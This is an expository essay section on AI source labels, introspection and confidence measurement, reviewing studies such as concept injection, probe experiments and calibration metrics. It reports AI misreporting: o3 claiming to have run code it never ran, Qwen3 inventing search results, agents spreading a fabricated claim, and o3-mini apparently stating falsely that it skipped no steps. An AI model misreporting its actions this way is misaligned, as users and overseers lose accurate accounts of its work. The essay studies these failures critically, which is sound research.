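Some source labels describe actions, such as "I looked this up" or "I ran the code". These are easier to check than labels that describe a model's computation, such as "recalled", because the software around the model can record every tool it uses. Readers will probably trust them more, too.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code that it had not run. Another user gave o3 some documents to read, and the model claimed to have spent a whole weekend on them when it had spent 36 seconds. The user pointed out that such a claim could easily be true of a person given the same task. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud also fits this pattern.

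A later test, *how do you know an llm actually used its tools*, looked at whether models claim to have used search tools they don't have. Qwen3 did so and made up the results, even when its instructions ruled this out, while the Llama and Kimi models didn't. Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so the test shows that the problem occurs but gives only a rough idea of how often. It recommends checking a model's claims about tools against the log.

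False claims about sources can also spread between models. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of AI agents that emailed charities about their tool. One charity, Heifer, replied only that it couldn't accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it, and the claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 later told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when OpenAI's o3 had done that test.

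The first agent to mention "validation" misdescribed an email. The agents that repeated the claim had read a message that supported it, so they could have correctly labelled its source as that message. A source label that covers only the last step can therefore be accurate even if the claim began as a confabulation.

### Sources found after the answer

A model can produce an answer from its weights, then search the prompt for a passage that agrees with it and cite that passage as if it were the source. Wallat and colleagues drew attention to such citations in 2024. The passage may support the answer, and that may be enough for a reader who only wants to check the answer. But the citation is wrong as a source label if the model would have given the same answer without reading the passage.

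In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested how well models identify the sentences behind an answer. They used five datasets with 500 question-document pairs each. They gave a model the document, the question and the answer, and asked for the numbers of the sentences that had contributed to the answer. Then they asked the question again with only those sentences. If the sentences were the source, they should be enough to produce the same answer.

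This worked in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The researchers also tried an ordinary search that selected sentences by their similarity to the question. When it kept a tenth of the text, the selected sentences reproduced the answer in 63% of cases on average. The comparison isn't exact, since the search may have kept more text than the models did. But the search did about as well as two of the three models without any information about how the answers had been produced. All three models are fairly old by now.

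The test can be wrong in both directions. A citation that includes the sentence the model used will fail if it omits a heading needed to understand that sentence. If the model can answer without the source, it will give the same answer whatever sentences it receives, so even a citation to an irrelevant sentence will pass.

Lin and colleagues propose searching for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, instead of trusting the model to name one. Their sets always pass the test by design. Each set shows which part of the document is enough for the answer, which is useful to a journalist with 35 pages of police records to check. But the model may not have relied on that part when it had the whole document.

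### What a reasoning trace leaves out

The label "inferred" may be wrong even when a model writes out a derivation and then an answer that follows from it, because the model may have produced the answer another way. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it resembles thinking aloud more than a shopper's later explanation. But Ericsson and Simon's argument may not apply to the trace, because it assumes that people who think aloud are voicing what is already in their short-term memory, while a model generates its trace as text.

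Anthropic's researchers traced three derivations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. One needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, and the other two needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate without a tool. In the third, the user also said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the researchers found | Fitting label |
|---|---|---|---|
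| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation | The model used the square root of 64 | Inferred |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation | Guessed |
| The same cosine, with the user's answer | A value of 0.8 | The model worked backwards from the user's answer | Taken from the prompt |

In the third case, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The cosine had to be 4/5, or 0.8, to give the user's answer of 4, so the model wrote 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the components that represented the user's 4 or the division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the derivation changed to match it. In the square root problem, the model reached the correct root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

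The third derivation shows a cosine, a multiplication and a result, in the usual order. The model did make an inference, but it worked backward from the answer. The label "inferred" would be misleading here because it suggests that the derivation independently supports the user's result.

These are single examples, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they might find. Their method also misses parts of the computation. It didn't show why the model used the suggested answer, and they couldn't rule out a hidden calculation behind the guess.

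Larger studies can't trace each answer this way, so they change the prompt and observe the result. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions that contained hints to the answer and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their traces. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 test suggests that newer frontier models have the same problem. An accurate trace doesn't guarantee an accurate label, since one version of Qwen3-8B in that study learned to acknowledge suggestions only in its trace.

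### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried to infer a model's real reasons from its pattern of choices. They had models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Two drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

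The researchers used 400 such problems per theme, in several versions, to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They fitted the equation

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each d is the number of levels by which option A is better on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The term β₀ allows for a general preference for A or B.

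Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and there is no general preference. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 1.5. Drug B is two levels better on safety and one level better on adherence, which subtracts 2.4 and 0.5. The total is −1.4, so the equation predicts that the model will choose B. Safety contributes the most in B's favour, so the researchers call it the driver. If the model chooses B but gives adherence as its reason, that reason doesn't match the driver.

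On 100 new problems per theme, the equation predicted the models' choices 80% of the time. The attribute the models named matched the driver 61% of the time. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

Part of the shortfall comes from how the researchers measured it. When a model doesn't choose the predicted option, the attribute it names will normally favour the option it chose, so it can't match the driver. If all the matches come from the 80% of cases with a correct prediction, the models named the driver in about 76% of those. But many options had only one or two advantages to name. Assuming the researchers drew the levels evenly, I roughly calculate that a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would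 match about 60% of the time or slightly more. The stated reasons contain some information about what drove the choice, but less than the headline figure might suggest.

Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to rate how decisive each attribute was without choosing between the options. The highest-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the stated reason did. Making the choice first therefore did not make the models better at identifying the driver. According to Ericsson and Simon, Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that people explained their own behaviour no more accurately than observers did.

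To check that the drivers were real, the researchers removed information from 314 problems where the stated attribute and the driver differed. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated attribute changed it in 36%. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, because models sometimes chose differently when the researchers only reordered the options or asked again.

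Each model also had a version or setting that reasons before it answers. The table shows how often the stated attribute matched the driver, averaged across the three themes:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 56% | 44% |

Reasoning was associated with a better match in three of the four models, but it may not have given them more insight into their own decisions. If a model first writes "safety matters most" and then chooses the safer drug, its choice depends on the written reason, so the two will agree more often. Ministral is hard to compare because its reasoning version is a separately trained model, and its choices were also less predictable.

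These results concern the weight a model gives to information in its prompt, not whether it recalled or inferred an answer. The driver is also only estimated from behaviour, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model misreported its reason. The stated reason and the driver disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where two attributes had the most nearly equal influence, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly had more influence.

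### Where self-descriptions come from

Models learn what to write about themselves from their training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced this for statements about consciousness in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers have published intermediate versions and training data. The models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than current assistants have.

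Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from the web, books and other sources. They then fine-tune it on example conversations, and afterwards adjust it towards the kind of answers that human raters prefer. Šekrst counted how often certain phrases appear in the data for each stage. The phrase "As an AI language model" doesn't appear in the 383 billion tokens used to train Pythia. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a dataset that closely matches OLMo 2's pretraining text, but about 2,660 times per billion in that model's example conversations.

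OLMo 2's behaviour changed at the same stages. Šekrst gave it questions and unfinished texts about inner life, and measured how often it wrote about itself as an AI and how often it claimed an inner life when asked directly:

| Stage | Writes about itself as an AI | Claims an inner life |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| After example conversations | 31.1% | 25.2% |
| After preference training | 33.5% | 12.4% |
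| Final version | 33.8% | 8.0% |

The pretrained model could already write "I am an AI", but in 74% of those cases it was continuing a story about a chatbot. The example conversations made "I am an AI" the model's normal way of describing itself, and preference training then made it less likely to claim an inner life.

The final answers still depended heavily on the request. When Šekrst asked the model whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 runs. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When she asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 runs, with details such as morning birdsong and a walk by the river. Without the markers that normally show whose turn it is to speak, the share of texts in which it wrote about itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

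Source labels could arise in a similar way. Phrases like "I remember reading that" and "just a guess" are common in web text, and example conversations teach an assistant when to use them. Human raters see only the finished text, so if they prefer answers that begin "Based on what I know", the model will learn to write that whether or not it recalled the answer.

Šekrst argues that a model's report is evidence about an internal state only if the state helped to produce it. This is close to the requirement that a source label track the process behind an answer. She found no sign that the reports of the models she studied depended on such states, and concludes that their denials of consciousness are no better evidence than their claims to be conscious.

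Šekrst acknowledges that a learned phrase can still come to depend on an internal state. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that what they say depends on what they feel. Afendulev and colleagues' experiment with edited caches provides some evidence of this kind for reports about sources. Training explains why a model has the word "recalled" available, but phrase counts can't show whether it uses the word at the right times.

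### Confabulation and deception

A model that misreports its process may be confabulating or deceiving the user. In its work on honesty, Anthropic treats lying as making statements the model believes are false. By that standard, Claude's account of carrying the 1 would be a lie only if Claude had represented the method it really used as the true answer and then described a different one. The researchers found no evidence that it had. The explanation seems to have come from a separate skill that used no information about the two paths.

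Halstead and Westover describe a case that looks more like deception. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini instructions for finding the factors of 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. The summary of the model's reasoning suggests that it made some quick checks, noticed that it had skipped required steps, and decided to tell the user that it had skipped none. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it was so blatant. But the model often made the same claim when they repeated the prompt, even though it consistently failed to find any factors.

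This reading relies on the summary, and a reasoning trace can misdescribe how a model reached its answer. But the model can also draw on the text of the trace when it replies. If the summary is accurate, o3-mini had already written that it skipped steps, and its reply contradicted this. No such record existed for Claude's addition. The user who heard about o3's weekend of reading also doubted that the model was lying, since the claim achieved nothing. The claim read more like an actor improvising a human character and filling in the details.

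The two problems need different remedies. Anthropic's most effective methods against lying were fine-tuning models on general examples that discourage deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. These methods aim to make a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, which could stop o3-mini from claiming that it had followed every step. But Claude still couldn't describe its two paths if the part of the model that writes explanations has no information about them. At most, an honest model might say that it doesn't know how it got 95, much as people do when asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name.

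## Whether a label can draw on the model's internal states

A source label can track the process behind an answer only if the model's activations contain a signal that differs between, say, recall and inference, and the wording of the label depends on that signal. A probe can show that the signal exists but not that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe separately and the model never receives its output. For example, Brink and colleagues' probes could detect whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights, but this doesn't mean that the models could report the difference.

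In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested a language model and a probe on the same task. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and disturbed the activations for one of them without changing its words. The model had to name the altered sentence. The probe had to identify it from the model's activations just before the model answered. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

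Information can be present in a model long before the model can output it. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, which is very early, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe had barely improved, to 99.1%, but the model reached 89.6%. The probe even scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers made the disturbance four times as large as a typical activation and introduced it at the very start of the network. When they introduced it six layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. A poor report may therefore only mean that the signal arose at the wrong point in the network.

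### Recognising a name

Whether a model recognises a name could influence its source labels. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals of this recognition using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features indicated that the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others indicated that it couldn't.

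By artificially strengthening these directions, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about people it had learned about, or invent details about people it would otherwise have refused to discuss. They had found the directions in the base model, before chat training, so that training seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The directions also interfered with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a subject to where the model writes its answer.

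Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude in 2025. By default, the model tends to reply that it can't answer. Recognising a name suppresses this default, which makes sense if the model usually has facts about people whose names it recognises. But if a user asks for the name of Astrid Lindgren's childhood dentist, her familiar name may suppress the default even though the model has never stored the dentist's name, and the model may then invent one. A model that based its labels on recognition would mark this invented name "recalled".

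The misfire resembles familiarity without recollection, as when a person recognises a face but can't say where they saw it. In both cases, a sense or signal of recognition arises without the specific information you would expect with it.

The comparison is limited because the person can't recall an occasion, while the model lacks a fact. Even a model that retrieves the right dentist doesn't recollect anything in Tulving's sense. People can also report that something is familiar ("I know the face, but I can't place it"). Ferrando and colleagues showed that recognition affects whether a model answers, but not that the model can report recognising the name.

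An invented answer may also lack a distinct internal signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features of a small model for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature produced the opening word of a refusal and causally affected whether the model refused. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected only the topic, the phrasing and the format. The search therefore found no obvious signal on which to base the label "guessed", though a larger model or a different set of features might contain a general marker for made-up answers.

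### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's method for testing whether a report depends on an internal signal is concept injection, which he also used in his experiment on inserted answers. The main version works as follows:

1. He records a model's activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activations for other words. What remains represents the concept of bread.
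2. He tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. He adds the concept to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, and if the report comes before the model has mentioned the concept.

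The timing matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could detect it by reading its own output. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters, which any reader could have inferred from the text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey also ran 100 trials without an injection and found no false positives in any of the released Claude models. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its successes. But some unreleased versions trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. The base models he tested did too, and no base model had more successes than false positives.

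Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. It made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more often than anything else. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things related to the planted concept. If the models had partial information about the concept, one would expect related guesses, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account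 of how people explain their choices.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. When the researchers put the planted word into the conversation beforehand, the models named the concept more often, but their detection rate rose less. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen named the right concept far less often. Many correct answers may therefore come from the injection pushing the word into the reply, not from the model identifying a "thought". In Zou and colleagues' experiment on altered positions, some internal components influenced whether a model reported a change, and others influenced which position it named.

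Qwen's detections of injected thoughts may partly reflect a tendency to say "yes". At one of the better settings, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of usable replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency doesn't fully explain the result.

A model can also have an internal signal of an injection and not report it. In replies that denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal. A researcher who read only the reply would wrongly conclude that the model had no signal.

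### An unusual state or an altered one?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned whether models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's trials, a model's activations are unusual exactly when someone has altered them, so a model that detects anything unusual would give the same answers as one that detects injections. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they used the prompt to make the model's state unusual, without injecting anything. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

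Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected some injected thoughts with very few false positives, matching Lindsey's pattern. But both also reported injected thoughts when the prompt alone had caused the obsession. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Llama mostly attributed the obsession to its activations, and Qwen mostly reported nothing unusual.

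Lindsey found some evidence in the other direction. He planted a concept in a model while it read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to report its "thought" or to copy the sentence. The Claude models did both well above chance, so the planted concept didn't simply replace the text. However, a model can copy the sentence correctly without identifying why the planted concept is active.

This result is discouraging for source labels, because "injected" and "caused by the prompt" are labels for where a state came from, and the models in Singh and colleagues' test couldn't apply them. A general ability to detect unusual states wouldn't help a model apply "recalled" or "inferred", since there is nothing unusual about recalling or inferring a birthplace.

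### What a classifier can predict from the input

A second group of experiments in *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw sentences about good and bad behaviour, each with a label calculated from its activations, and then had to predict the labels of new sentences. Success seemed to show that the model had access to those activations.

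Singh and colleagues pointed out that such labels also reflect the meaning of the sentences. A model could learn that one label goes with "I told my baby I hated her" and the other with kinder sentences, without using its activations. To test this, they shuffled the good and bad labels before working out which direction in the activations to use. The new direction was just as real but no longer matched an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

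They applied the same idea to the test closest to a source label. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models prompts that contradicted a fact stored in their weights, such as a prompt naming Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model and sorted the results into three levels. The models then had to predict these levels from examples.

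Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do the same task without the false statement. It received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form they have before the model processes them in context.

| Model and answer | Model's own accuracy | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, stored answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, answer from the prompt | 54% | 55% |
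| Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer from the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The researchers suspect that the classifier used how common the names are, because models hold facts about common subjects more firmly. Labelling facts about Lindgren "recalled" because she is famous has the same problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifier learned from up to 450 examples and the models from 30. The result also doesn't prove that the models used the names in the same way, but it does mean that their success isn't evidence that they can access anything beyond the input.

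This objection doesn't apply to Afendulev and colleagues' experiment with edited caches, because the text was identical in both runs.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information can. Binder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

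Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its reply, up to the tenth, without writing the reply first.
- It predicts how it would decide an ethical dilemma if it could reason about it first.
- It identifies which of five versions of a question led to one of its replies.
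- It writes indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). In the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the decisions it later made after reasoning than its answers were when it was asked to decide immediately.

That last result may not require self-knowledge. The researchers found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it spread its attention over more of the dilemma. The model might have considered the problem more broadly, which would bring its answer closer to one reached by reasoning.

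A more general difficulty is that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took this into account. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

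ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. For the second measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better and compared the probabilities of its possible answers.

If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match any other model's, even a very similar one's. Some of the models tested differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in describing itself. A second experiment, on word prediction, had the same result.

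The models judged grammar well by either measure, so confusion about the questions doesn't by itself explain why the two measures often disagreed about individual sentences. The models seem to have used different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to produce sentences, much as Claude's explanation of addition differed from how it added.

Naphade and colleagues mostly compared each model with quite different ones, so similarity could account for at least part of their result. Song and colleagues' design rules out that explanation, but they tested open models from 2024 on questions about language, and newer models might do better on other tasks. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

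A test that avoids self-reports also found limited success. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models answered multiple-choice questions again after being told that their first answers were wrong. They could no longer see those answers, but a model that could anticipate its first answer would avoid it. Several models changed their answers more often than when told only that the first answer had been lost, and newer and larger models tended to do better. For two models, however, the results could also be explained by a cruder strategy, answering more randomly.

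A model could predict its own output without being able to tell how it produced that output, so even clear success at self-prediction would be little evidence that its source labels are accurate.

### Training a model to report what it knows

A model's reports of whether it knows something are closer to source labels, because a model with nothing stored about a subject should call its answer a guess. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, 2026) trained models to make such reports. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and asked whether the model knew the answer in a separate one, so the model couldn't judge an answer it had already written.

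The training method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer that it reported knowing, none for a wrong answer that it reported knowing, and one point otherwise. If the score had depended only on whether the report matched the answer's correctness, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and reporting that it knew none of the answers.

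The researchers measured the reports with a version of d′, which compares how often a model claims to know the answers it gets right with how often it claims to know the ones it gets wrong. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93. The published figures imply that the model claimed to know about 58% of the answers it got right both before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it claimed to know fell from about 50% to 23%. Without this training, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same as the trained Qwen model.

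Such a model could have learned which questions sound easy. Park and colleagues therefore taught the small model invented facts before training its reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised reporting on them. Knowing what people tend to know couldn't have helped. But the model had learned only half of the question-answer pairs, and its accuracy of 51% suggests that the test also included the half it hadn't learned. If so, it might have recognised the questions it had seen in training, which is again closer to familiarity than to checking whether it could retrieve the answer.

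The reward also depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model is right to report that it knows the answer "Sweden" whether it recalls it or infers it from Lindgren's name. Such training could improve the label "guessed" but wouldn't teach a model to distinguish "recalled" from "inferred".

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) offers a possible reason why a model may be unable to report something it uses. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For example, the character Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers set these preferences at random and never stated them. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight each character gave to each attribute.

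Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With more training, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, even though the researchers had never trained the model to describe the preferences.

The information about preferences now appeared five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suspect that this was early enough for the parts that put information into words to use it. An experiment supports this: a 14-billion-weight version described its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

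They then compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they described those choices. In the models with accurate descriptions, the choices and descriptions relied on more of the same components, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. Researchers can use this overlap to check whether a report is grounded in the model's internal states without judging the report's content. But the preferences were lasting traits learned in training, so describing them doesn't show that a model can report how it produced one particular answer.

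Training can also make reports accurate for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that models trained in the usual way to report an internal signal often relied on something else correlated with it, a problem they call causal bypass. In training examples for source labels, claims about famous subjects would usually be labelled "recalled", so a model could learn to base the label on the subject's fame. Tang and colleagues reduced causal bypass by altering the internal signal and training the model to report the altered value. The equivalent for source labels would be to train on same-answer comparisons.

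### Which causes count

Comșa and Shanahan count any accurate report as introspective if a causal process links it to the state it describes, even if the model's access to that state isn't direct or private. This definition fits theories that people understand themselves much as they understand others, by interpreting behavior.

In their example, Gemini usually answered that it had no temperature setting when they asked it to estimate the setting. They also asked it to write a sentence about elephants first and judge the setting from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the report through the style of the sentence. Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud had no such causal link to anything it did.

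A model whose guesses tend to be vague ("somewhere in Scandinavia") could label them "guessed" in the same way, but so could any reader.

Singh and colleagues set a much higher standard. They require that the report depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and that the model represent those states as its own. As a counterexample, they describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its reports would be reliable and have an internal cause, but few people would say that the program monitors itself. Lindsey has a similar requirement and acknowledges that he didn't directly demonstrate that it was met.

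The extra requirement that a label involve a representation of the model's own states matters little to a reader who wants to know where a claim came from. A simple mechanism that wrote "recalled" whenever retrieval had produced the answer would be very useful to that reader, even without such a representation. The requirement matters more to people who treat these labels as evidence of a mind.

### Applying the results to one answer

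None of these studies tested the labels "recalled", "inferred" and "guessed". The proposed experiment with the invented Ada Merrin makes it easier to see what each ability could contribute. Its three copies of a model all answer "Peru", but the first has learned her country of birth, the second only her town, Tolvet, and the town's country, and the third nothing about her. If they have the abilities described above, one would expect the following:

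| Ability | Learned the country | Inferred it from the town | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising her name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicting its own answer | "Peru" | "Peru" | Perhaps "Peru" |
| Reporting whether it knows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detecting an unusual state | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect |

The evidence is therefore most promising for "guessed", because two of these abilities would distinguish the third copy from the other two, while none would distinguish the first from the second.

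To do that, a model would need to use a trace of the intermediate step. If the second copy works out the answer from the town, its activations should represent Tolvet just before it writes "Peru". A report such as "inferred from Tolvet" could draw on that representation. But even Lindsey's best model usually failed to name a planted concept, and Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that some of the successes didn't involve identifying the concept.

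The second copy could also produce the right explanation without using the trace. It has stored Merrin's birthplace, so when someone asks for a label, it can retrieve "Tolvet" and construct a plausible inference. It would be using information that isn't in the conversation, but it still wouldn't be reporting how it had reached "Peru". To distinguish this from a label that does use the trace, an experimenter would have to remove the trace of Tolvet but leave the stored fact in place before asking for the label.

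## What confidence measures leave out

A model might be 80% confident that Ada Merrin was born in Peru because it learned this directly, or because it inferred it from her town. Researchers have several ways to measure a model's confidence and check whether it is justified. These measures help a user decide whether to believe the answer, but they give the same result whether the model recalled it or inferred it.

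### How researchers measure confidence

One measure is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of L tokens, researchers often average the logarithms of these probabilities:

confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the average corresponds to 60% per token. Averaging prevents long answers from scoring low just because they are long. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applied this measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Gemma 2, for example, was right on 31% of trivia questions in the quarter where its answers were least probable, and on 86% in the quarter where they were most probable.

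Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but models tend to give round numbers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. Stated confidence may also be only weakly related to accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) had ten open models estimate their chances of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. Before any special training, the correlation between these estimates and the models' accuracy averaged 0.04.

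Doing a task doesn't necessarily improve a model's estimates of its own performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four language models judged their performance on tasks such as trivia questions. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people seemed to adjust their expectations afterwards.

Token probability has a different weakness. A model can be sure of a fact but divide its probability between several wordings, such as "Sweden" and "in Sweden". Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, avoids this problem. Researchers sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

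semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If ten sampled answers all mean Sweden, the entropy is 0. If eight mean Sweden, one Norway and one Denmark, it is about 0.64. Low entropy therefore means that the answer is stable, whether or not it is true.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

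ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence ratings are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* gives an example. Model A marks every answer 90% and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Model B is right 80% of the time, and marks its right answers 95% and its wrong ones 60%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, a much worse score than Model A's. But Model B's ratings perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while Model A's are the same for both.

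AUROC, called AUC in earlier examples, shows this difference. When applied to confidence, it is the Type 2 AUC from the word-pair test. Model B scores 1, and Model A scores 0.5 because its ratings are all tied.

AUROC also depends on how well someone does the task, which makes it hard to compare how well different people or models judge their own performance. Psychologists therefore use the ratio meta-d′/d′. d′ measures performance on the task, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the choices, and a lower ratio means they reflect less.

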